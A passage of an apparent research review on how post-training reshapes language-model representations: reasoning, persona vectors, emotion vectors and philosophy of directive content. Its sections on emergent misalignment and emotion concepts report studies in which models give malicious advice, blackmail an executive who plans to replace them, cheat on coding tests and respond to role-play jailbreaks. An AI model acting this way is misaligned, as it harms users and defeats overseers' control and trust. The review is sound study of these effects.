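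| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation also changes the steps. Their controls show that the choice of vector matters. In two ORZ pairs, steering with a randomly chosen type of step reduced recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model.

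This explains somewhat less of the gain than the 76% average suggests. For the 7B and 32B models, the hybrids closed only about half the gap on the two harder sets of problems. The reasoning model also contributes a great deal by flagging every point where the base model would do something different.

A steering vector can work in the base model even if the base model doesn't use it on its own. Training could have found a combination of directions that never occur together in ordinary text. But the hybrids do show that the base model's later layers can turn a handful of added directions into much better reasoning, so much of the machinery the ORZ models needed was already in the base model.

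The low recovery for distilled models can be consistent with Jake Ward and colleagues' evidence of reuse in one of them. If distillation builds a new connection from an old direction, steering the base model along that direction should fail, because the base model lacks the connection. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their way of training the vectors may work less well for distilled models. A distilled model is trained to imitate its teacher's wording as well as its reasoning, and a dozen vectors may be too few to reproduce a different writing style.

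### Drift under supervised and reinforcement training

Distillation seems to change a model's wording much more than reinforcement learning does. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems. They trained one with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. They trained the other two with supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a larger Qwen model, one with that model's long-reasoning mode on and the other with it off.

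Huan and colleagues measured how far training moved each layer's activations. They found the two directions along which the activations varied most and compared the average position along them before and after training. The table gives this shift for three types of task, and also gives accuracy on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions.

| | Reinforcement learning | Supervised, long reasoning | Supervised, no long reasoning |
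|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on maths | 8.5 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Shift on other reasoning tasks | 3.5 | 6.7 | 10.9 |
| Shift on non-reasoning tasks | 36.9 | 38.2 | 113.7 |
| Accuracy on non-reasoning tasks (base model: 45.7%) | 53.2% | 21.1% | 29.0% |

Reinforcement learning shifted the activations least on every type of task and produced the best maths results. Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the base model's representations, while supervised training disrupts them and causes the model to forget general skills.

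The figures for non-reasoning tasks do not support the second half of that conclusion well. The model with long supervised reasoning moved hardly more than the reinforcement-learning model (38.2 and 36.9), yet it scored 32 points lower. The shift is also measured as an average position along only two directions, which a new feature along a third direction would not affect. A small shift is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning created no new representations.

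The reinforcement-learning and supervised models differ more clearly in their outputs. Huan and colleagues checked where the base model ranked each token that a trained model chose, a method Lin and colleagues had used to support the superficial alignment hypothesis. In the answer to a riddle about weights, 15 of the reinforcement-learning model's tokens differed in rank, compared with 390 of the supervised model's. In a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158, and the supervised model's differing tokens included many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The supervised counts are higher partly because supervised models write longer answers.

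Reinforcement learning probably changes the model less than supervised training does because the model trains on its own answers. Training can only reinforce answers the model produces, and those are mostly answers to which it already gave high probability. This would also explain why Park and colleagues found fewer new attention heads after reinforcement learning than after supervised training.

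### Latent policy states

Reasoning also has an order, which a comparison of single directions or average positions ignores. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied how activations change from one sentence to the next. They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence and compressed them into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. Their statistical model assumes that at each step *t* the language model is in one of a few hidden states, $s_t$, and that each state has its own rule for what comes next:

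$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \text{noise}$$

A table gives the probability that one state follows another. Harrasse and colleagues call the states latent policy states, and some correspond to recognisable stages of reasoning. In the smallest reasoning model, for example, one state accounted for 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work.

They compared four base models with their reasoning versions, three of them distilled from R1 and the fourth QwQ-32B. In all four pairs, the order of the states was less random in the reasoning model. On a measure that is 0 when every next state is equally likely, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.48 to 0.60 and the smallest Qwen model from 0.39 to 0.61. Despite the paper's title, persistence, the chance of staying in the same state, changed less consistently. It rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in Llama but barely changed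 in two of the Qwen models.

States lasted longer in the reasoning model even on GSM8K problems that both versions of Qwen 14B solved (8.7 sentences on average, compared with 2.9 in the base model), so greater accuracy does not explain the difference. The text might explain it instead, because each model's activations came from its own answers. A model that writes six sentences of checking in a row will appear to stay in a "checking" state, whatever happens inside it. Running both models on the same text, as Jake Ward and colleagues did, would help separate the effect of the text from differences inside the models.

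Harrasse and colleagues describe two interventions as causal evidence that the states matter. In one, they shuffled which rule applied to which sentence, and the predictions of the next activations became much worse. This confirms that the rules differ, but the shuffling changes only the statistical model, so it cannot show that the language model's answers depend on the states.

The other intervention did change a language model. Every 20 tokens, the researchers matched the base model's activations to the nearest state of the reasoning model and pushed them towards the state that usually comes next. They tested this on problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. On GSM8K, the smallest Qwen model then solved 60% of these problems at least once in eight new attempts, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 46%. On other problem sets, the figures were between 22% and 33%.

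These numbers overstate the benefit of steering because the baseline is zero only by selection. The test includes only problems that the base model failed eight times in a row. If the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, it has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts. In eight new attempts, it then has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once without steering. A fair baseline would give the unsteered model eight new attempts too.

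The evidence again favours reorganisation as the source of the states. Rules from a reasoning model lost 17% of their predictive power when applied to the base model's activations, while rules from a base model lost 25% when applied to the reasoning model's. Harrasse and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reorganises a "scaffold" that the base model already has. In a separate run that trained Llama on R1's reasoning, the number of states it used on MATH-500 grew from about two to nine in the first quarter of training, so much of the final organisation was new. Both findings would fit if fine-tuning puts existing steps in a new order. That would be close to what Venhoff and colleagues mean by learning "when", although they attribute this mainly to reinforcement learning and most of these models were distilled.

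### What a model can solve in many attempts

The best-known dispute about reinforcement learning concerns behaviour. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it lets a model solve problems that its base model could not solve at all. They measured this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. To reduce noise, researchers usually draw a larger number of answers *n*, count the correct ones *c*, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* answers includes a correct one:

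$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 10 answers to a problem are correct, pass@1 is 0.2. Of the 120 ways to choose three of the ten answers, 56 contain only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better at small *k*, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at *k* = 128.

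A hypothetical test with two problems shows how the pass@k curves of a base model and its trained version can cross. The base model solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%, but in 256 attempts the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

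Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more efficient at finding correct solutions but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. They checked whether the base models had reached the right answers by luck. For 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, at least one solution had sound reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

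They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two competition problems. Less varied output explains only part of the loss at large *k*, because the trained model still fell behind when the researchers raised its output randomness to match the base model's. A distilled model scored higher than its base model at every *k*, which agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' view that distillation can add something new.

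If the conclusion holds, reinforcement learning appears to reweight whole solutions that the base model could already produce. This is weaker evidence about representations, because pass@k would look the same whether the model came to prefer a solution because training connected an existing direction to a new use or because it created a feature that detects promising approaches.

### Correct answers and correct reasoning

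Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky answers. They count an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and they use another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of the base model up to 1,024 attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The 2025 result is more convincing because the base model's training data predates those problems. The two models differed little on two easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

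The disagreement with Yue and colleagues depends partly on who checks the reasoning. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems, Yue and colleagues found that the base model reasoned soundly in five of the six solved problems they could judge clearly, but that is a very small sample. Wen and colleagues used a model to check far more solutions, but that model is itself a distilled reasoning model and might mark a base model's terse solution as incomplete. Wen and colleagues repeated the judgements and read through some of the hardest cases to limit such errors.

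Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding correct answers tends to encourage correct reasoning. Their proof concerns GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, which scores each answer relative to a group of answers to the same problem:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

*R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and μ and σ are the group's average and standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a score of 1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong answer gets −0.58 and becomes less likely. The proof assumes that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does. Sound reasoning then gets a positive score on average, even though *R* depends only on the answer.

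The theorem is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view, because the model has to produce some sound reasoning before training can reinforce it. A gap that remained however many attempts the base model got would count against that view. Results from 1,024 attempts suggest such a gap but don't prove it.

Longer training might also change the result. Wen and colleagues describe ProRL, in which another group trained a model for much longer and reported new patterns of reasoning. That group also acknowledged a loss at large *k*, and suggested that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and used too narrow a range of problems. In another project, AceReason-Nemotron, the trained model kept its lead up to 1,024 attempts, including on recent programming problems where guessing is hard. This conflicts with Yue and colleagues' programming results, so the outcome probably depends on the training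 recipe.

### Problems with no correct attempt

Work from 2026 has shifted the focus from whether reinforcement learning can add abilities to which problems a model can learn from. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that new reasoning would be most useful on these problems. It argues that training needs outside structure before rewards can help there, and that a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can take a model beyond what its base model could solve.

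Reinforcement learning can make a model lose the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only rarely. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has only an 8% chance of containing a correct one. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the model, and the rare solution may disappear before it is rewarded. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that, in a controlled study with 3,000 problems, models trained with ordinary GRPO stopped solving problems that the base model could sometimes solve. Keeping the model's output close to the base model's on such problems, and reinforcing only problems with enough correct answers, preserved the rare solutions.

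This suggests that the decline at large *k* results from how developers usually run the training, not from a fixed limit of reinforcement learning. But it doesn't show that reinforcement learning creates new reasoning. Preserving rare solutions only prevents a loss, and a trained model that solves a problem the base model failed a thousand times might still be combining steps the base model already had.

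### Proofs of open problems

By late 2026, reasoning models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. No one could expect a base model to produce such a proof in a thousand attempts, but the dispute over new abilities remains unsettled because it is unclear which stage of training made the proofs possible. The models had better pretraining than those in the 2025 studies, had also undergone supervised fine-tuning, and often worked for a long time or in teams of agents.

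Even if reinforcement learning was essential, it may have worked by making old steps more reliable. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model will succeed in more than a third of its attempts. It can then prove a theorem that was practically out of reach without having learned any new kind of step. To test this explanation, researchers would have to train the same base model with and without each later stage, give every version the same tools and number of attempts, and compare the representations behind the individual steps.

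## Character traits and emotions learned from text

A base model learns about people as well as reasoning from its pretraining text. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the customer's mood can better predict what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model continues a short story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job, and it has David write her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

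Fine-tuning trains the model to write as one character, the assistant, so a representation of malice that helped predict a villain's next line during pretraining could affect how the model treats its users.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this effect emergent misalignment, and it largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

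In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment by training GPT-4o on bad advice. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers showed no such change.

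Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini. Wang and colleagues suggest that, because a reward carries so little information, the training may use a representation the model already has.

To look for it, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ranked the latents by how much more active they became after the bad fine-tuning, steered the model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The latent with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role.

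Adding the direction of this "toxic persona" latent to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed their misalignment. The toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm produced factual errors. "Misaligned" therefore seems to cover several kinds of character.

The latent could already produce misaligned answers before the bad training, so the training did not have to create it or connect it to the assistant's behaviour. Making the latent more active, which is reweighting, could have been enough. This would also explain why the change is easy to reverse. Fine-tuning a misaligned copy on 120 samples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%.

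The evidence that the latent dates from pretraining is less direct. All the copies came from the post-trained GPT-4o, and a dictionary learned from pretraining text would probably miss anything learned only in fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) adds some support from four open-weight models. Steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million documents from an open pretraining corpus for the sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

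Steering shows that a representation can cause misalignment, but not that training on bad data needs that representation to cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same answers after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious, so the difference in activations reflected only the description. This difference lay mostly within a few directions, which overlapped strongly across four unrelated topics.

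Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a narrow fine-tuning run. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it had nothing to generalise. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate what causes narrow behaviour to generalise. Nadaf also took the directions from an instruction-tuned model, so it is unclear whether they come from pretraining.

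### Traits in the base model

In Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. As Marks and colleagues summarise it, steering a model along one of these vectors produces the trait, and both prompts and training data can shift the model along it. The method relied on instructions to bring out each trait, so researchers had to adapt it for base models.

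In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) replaced the instructions with descriptions of a character, such as "Alex operates with intent to cause harm". The base model then continued a hypothetical situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. The researchers computed vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) by contrasting continuations that showed the trait with continuations that showed its opposite. They did this at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B.

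Working vectors for some traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished Instruct model.

The vectors also worked across different kinds of text. In the base model, a vector from third-person descriptions raised the "evil" score from a baseline below 2 out of 100, by 11 points in other descriptions and by 21 points in dialogue. So even before fine-tuning, a direction derived from descriptions of a character can affect what a character says. If the base model treats an assistant as one more speaker, fine-tuning would not have to build a new connection between the trait and the assistant's words, which fits reweighting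 better than recruitment.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues likewise conclude that post-training mainly changes how strongly the traits show. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of steering only for impoliteness. For evil and sycophancy, the effect dropped after preference optimisation, and the reinforcement learning that followed added little. The results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were less clear. "Evil" vectors taken from it before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the Instruct version.

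The assistant's own character also seems to draw on representations learned in pretraining. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three instruction-tuned models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average activation across all the roles from the average activation during its default behaviour. The model's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, shows how close it is to its usual character.

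They then added the axis from instruction-tuned models to two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". With the axis added, the completions described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI. As with the refusal directions, the experiment shows that the base models could use the axis, but not that they often did.

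In the fine-tuned models, Lu and colleagues also tested the axis by preventing the activations *h* from falling too low along it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

The vector *v* has length 1 and points along the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the activations' position along it, and τ is the minimum position. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2*v* to bring the position up to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. On jailbreaks that ask a model to play a harmful character, enforcing this minimum cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability tests.

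### Emotion concepts

A model can learn both moods and traits from the same text, although moods change faster. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without naming it. An emotion vector is the average activation over one emotion's stories minus the average across all emotions.

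The vectors follow the meaning of a situation more than its wording. When a user says their pain is gone after taking Tylenol, changing the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams makes the "terrified" vector more active, even though the user sounds happy.

Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model in two tests of misconduct. In one, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive about to replace it is having an affair. They used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 here because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. In the other, the model must write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible, but it can cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test cases. The table gives the results for steering at 5% of the activations' typical size.

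| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven such coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with equally strong steering towards it. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects do not depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Steering towards "desperate" could make the model cheat without any sign of emotion in what it wrote.

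The vectors represent the current speaker's emotion in much the same way whether the speaker is the user, the assistant or a character with an ordinary name. Sofroniew and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations largely come from pretraining. They stress that these findings do not show that the model feels anything.

To see what post-training changed, the researchers measured how active the same vectors were in the base model and the final model just before the assistant's reply. The two models' activity correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Post-training made "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active and "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" less active. These changes were very similar for both kinds of prompt, with a correlation of 0.90.

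This looks like reweighting, but the comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both models. The researchers did not check whether post-training had changed the directions, and they ran the blackmail and cheating tests only on post-trained models. A base model might represent a desperate character just as well without the same link to cheating. Steering the base model while it continues a story about a programmer with an impossible deadline would help test this.

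### Selecting a character

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in 2026, offers a single explanation for these findings. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In its strictest form, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating. Each training example, with prompt *x* and answer *y*, is evidence about which character is speaking:

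$$P(\text{character} \mid x, y) \propto P(\text{character}) \times P(y \mid x, \text{character})$$

As an invented example, suppose a model assigns a 98% probability to a conscientious assistant and 2% to a malicious one. The conscientious assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. After one training example of insecure code, the probability of the malicious assistant rises to about 51%, and after two it reaches 98%. The malicious assistant also gives bad advice about money and medicine, so training on insecure code makes that advice more likely too. If the user had asked for insecure code, both assistants would have written it equally often, and the example would have left the probabilities at 98% and 2%.

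This explanation accounts for the effect of the security course in Betley and colleagues' experiment, and for the features that respond to villains. It also predicts that a little good data can restore the original character. But framing does not always have the same effect. Nadaf's model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time when the same code was framed as educational. If the model were inferring a malicious author, the educational version should have led to fewer misaligned answers.

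If fine-tuning only selects one of a model's existing characters, the others should remain intact. Costa and Vicente tested this in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) by having models answer a morality questionnaire as 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme answers 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four families of models, the consistency of a character's repeated answers fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning in general, but the insecure code made it worse. Harmful training seems to make the model's characters less distinct as well as changing which one it plays.

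### Dispositions of the model's own

The rival reading is that post-training gives the model dispositions that don't belong to any character it learned to describe. These dispositions should also appear when the model is not speaking as the assistant. Marks and colleagues report one such case. In their test, a user says a coin flip will decide whether the model gets a harmless probability question or a request to help poison a city's water supply. The model then continues the user's message and says how the coin landed. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

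The preference must come from post-training, but it could still be the assistant's. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or that the model has learned to write conversations that go the way the assistant would like. Because the selection account can accommodate either explanation, it is hard to refute. The evidence against it would be stronger if the preference remained after researchers removed the directions for the assistant's character and traits, or if no description of a character could make the base model behave the same way. If a description could reproduce the whole pattern, including the coin flips, there would be little need for the rival reading.

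Fine-tuning might also reuse pretrained characters but create a new rule for switching between them. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs through 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switched to Bob, neither character would lie, but the model as a whole would still withhold information it contains.

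Current methods might miss a rule like this. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that representations from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that post-training builds from scratch, which would make reuse look more common than it is. They also expect that much longer post-training will give models more chance to develop goals outside any character. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without characters to draw on, since networks trained from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level.

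## What makes a representation directive

Steering can show that a direction drives a model's behaviour, but not whether the direction is a description or an instruction. Philosophers have proposed several tests for telling the two apart, though they had animals and brains in mind and disagree about some simple cases. Most of the tests depend on facts that researchers could in principle check in a language model, such as why training preserved a state and which later parts of the network use it.

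### The hen's food call

Millikan's test depends on history. A thing's proper function is, roughly, what earlier things of its type did that explains why the type has persisted. The eyeblink reflex's proper function is to keep foreign matter out of the eye, because the reflex spread by doing that, even though many blinks keep nothing out. A thing can therefore have a function it rarely performs, and Millikan uses this to explain how a representation can be wrong. Philosophers call theories that derive content from such functions teleosemantics.

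Millikan argues that a thought nobody has had before can still have a function, which it gets from the mechanisms that produce and use it rather than from its own history. Her example is a chameleon, whose skin has a mechanism with the function of matching the animal's colour to its surroundings, which hides it from predators. If the chameleon sits on something unusual and turns a colour that no chameleon has turned before, that colour still has the function of hiding it. In the same way, someone's desire to climb Mount Everest backward gets its function from the mechanisms that produce and use desires. A similar explanation is needed for language models, because most of their internal states occur in response to text that was not in the training data. Training did, however, shape the weights that produce and use those states.

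On Millikan's account, a representation is directive if it has a proper function of guiding the mechanisms that use it, often called its consumers, so that they bring about its satisfaction condition. A representation can have this function and fail to perform it. For example, the desire that it rain tomorrow is directive, although nothing it leads a person to do will make it rain. A descriptive representation has a truth condition that must hold if its consumers are to perform their own functions in the normal way.

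Some representations are both directive and descriptive. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it is directive and means something like "come here and eat". Coming to the call feeds the chicks only if there is food where the hen is, so the call is also descriptive and means "here's food". Millikan calls these pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

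The call presumably makes the chicks run directly, without their first combining a belief about food with a desire to eat and then deciding to run. Millikan therefore considers pushmi-pullyu representations more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directives. An animal has to combine facts with goals before it can use either of the pure kinds, and that requires some ability to make inferences. But she suspects that people still use the primitive kind. For example, an intention to travel on Friday makes a person go, and it also lets them know not to arrange anything else for that day.

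A direction in a language model could easily both describe something and direct behaviour too, so evidence that it directs behaviour is not evidence that it has stopped describing anything.

### Producing a condition or relying on it

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) keeps the idea that content depends on functions but drops the requirement that each representation have one producer and one consumer. This makes his account easier to apply to a transformer, where many components may read the same direction. He starts from outcomes, which he calls task functions, that a system produces robustly under varying conditions and that some process has stabilised. The process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping an organism alive. Training a language model is plausibly a kind of learning from feedback.

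It is tempting to say that inputs cause descriptive representations and that directive representations cause outputs. Shea thinks this is often true but that it is not what the difference consists in. A cell in a frog's eye could represent where a fly is even if the cell responds only to patches of light that attract flies, and so fires before any fly arrives. What matters is how the represented condition helps to explain the system's success. Suppose that an internal state *R* correlates with a condition *C*. In plain words, Shea's definitions are:

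- *R* is directive about *C* if *R*'s producing *C* helps to explain how the system performs its task functions.
- *R* is descriptive about *C* if the fact that *C* holds when *R* occurs helps to explain this, by a route other than *R*'s producing *C*.

Without the last clause, every successful directive would automatically count as a description too. If a state makes an animal get sugar, the animal usually does get sugar when the state occurs, and this helps explain why learning preserved the state. So "get sugar" would also mean "sugar is on its way".

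Shea's standard example is the motor command for raising the right arm. The command makes the arm go up, so it is directive. Raising the arm shifts the body's weight, and other motor systems compensate by tensing muscles in the legs and pelvis. They respond to the command itself, so they act before sensory feedback about the movement could arrive. Tensing those muscles helps the person stay upright only if the arm does go up.

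The command is therefore also a description, which the balance system uses as information that the arm is about to rise. The command's role in causing the movement is irrelevant to this second role, because the balance system would do just as well with a signal that only detected some other sign that the arm was about to move.

Steering would not distinguish these two roles. If an experimenter artificially triggered the command, the arm would rise and the legs would tense, and the command would cause both effects equally. To discover that the command directs the arm but informs the legs, the experimenter would have to know what purpose each effect serves. The example also shows that a description can be about the future, which becomes important in the case of rhyme.

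### Artiga's objection

The philosopher Marc Artiga argued in 2014 that Millikan's account makes every representation directive. As Shea presents the argument, any descriptive representation is supposed to prompt some range of behaviours in its users, however wide. A belief that there is an umbrella in the closet might be supposed to make a person fetch it, lend it to a friend or not buy another. The belief then seems to have the directive content "do one of these things". The same reasoning applies to any other description, so none would be purely descriptive.

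The objection is especially serious for language models. Training can preserve a state only through the state's effect on token probabilities, so every preserved state is supposed to prompt some outputs. A direction for truth might favour "correct" after one question, "yes" after another and a long explanation after a third.

Shea replies that a condition like "one of these many things happens" is a poor explanation. If someone stays dry because they fetched the umbrella, the explanation must include the fact that the umbrella was in the closet. Adding that the belief led to some item on a long list would not improve it. Many representations with clearly different contents would also share almost the same list. Millikan can reply similarly, because she derives directive content from the most direct explanation of how the behaviour normally succeeds.

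The reply works well for the umbrella. It may not settle the question as clearly for a direction in a language model, because it relies on judging which explanations are good. If a direction leads to apologies, warnings and changes of subject, some researchers will see only a list of outputs, while others will see one outcome, a refusal.

### Triggers

Millikan's and Shea's definitions leave open the more basic question of whether a state that controls behaviour needs to represent anything. Zina Ward (2026) takes up this question in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. The challenge, which William Ramsey posed in 2007, is to say what a state has to do in a system to count as a representation. Most answers concern representations that describe, and Ward looks for one that fits states that shape what a system does.

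Many states that reliably cause an outcome are not representations. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle becomes more likely to contract. When a heart contracts, the blood distributes oxygen, but it would be strange to say that the heart is telling the blood to do this. Zina Ward calls these states triggers. A purely causal account fully explains how they produce their outcomes.

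On her account, a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex might lead the monkey to grasp with different fingers, from different starting positions, depending on the object. A person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. In both cases the behaviour can vary while the outcome stays the same, and saying that the state represents the outcome helps explain how the system does this.

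The state only has to be capable of such flexibility. A monkey that has always grasped things the same way may still represent grasping, if the same state would have produced a different movement had the monkey lost a finger. The state's contribution also has to be specific, so that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. Some states of the cerebellum keep a person balanced during a throw, but they do not represent "throw the ball", because people need balance for nearly every action.

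The test is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those are two behaviours, then the heart has several ways to move blood and passes the test. Zina Ward suggests that the purpose of the explanation or the consumer of the representation could determine which behaviours count as different, but acknowledges that both suggestions have problems. The difficulty is worse for language models because almost any change in the prompt changes the wording of the answer. If every new wording counted as a new behaviour, the test would be far too easy to pass.

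Older models of signalling, which go back to David Lewis, seem to imply the opposite of Zina Ward's view. In these models, a signal is a command if the receiver always responds in the same way, and an assertion if the receiver first has to work out what to do. Ward replies that these models start from the assumption that the signal is a representation and only determine which kind it is. The two views are also compatible if a directive is tightly tied to an outcome and only loosely to the movements that produce it.

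### Price and the detection of success

Carolyn Price proposed an earlier test in her 2001 book *Functions in Mind*, but her readers disagree about what it is. On one reading that Zina Ward considers, a state has directive content only if the movements it controls serve different functions on different occasions, as when a person raises an arm to greet a friend or to shade their eyes. Ward objects that a bacterium's tail also serves different functions, such as escaping danger and finding food, no matter how simple the machinery that drives it.

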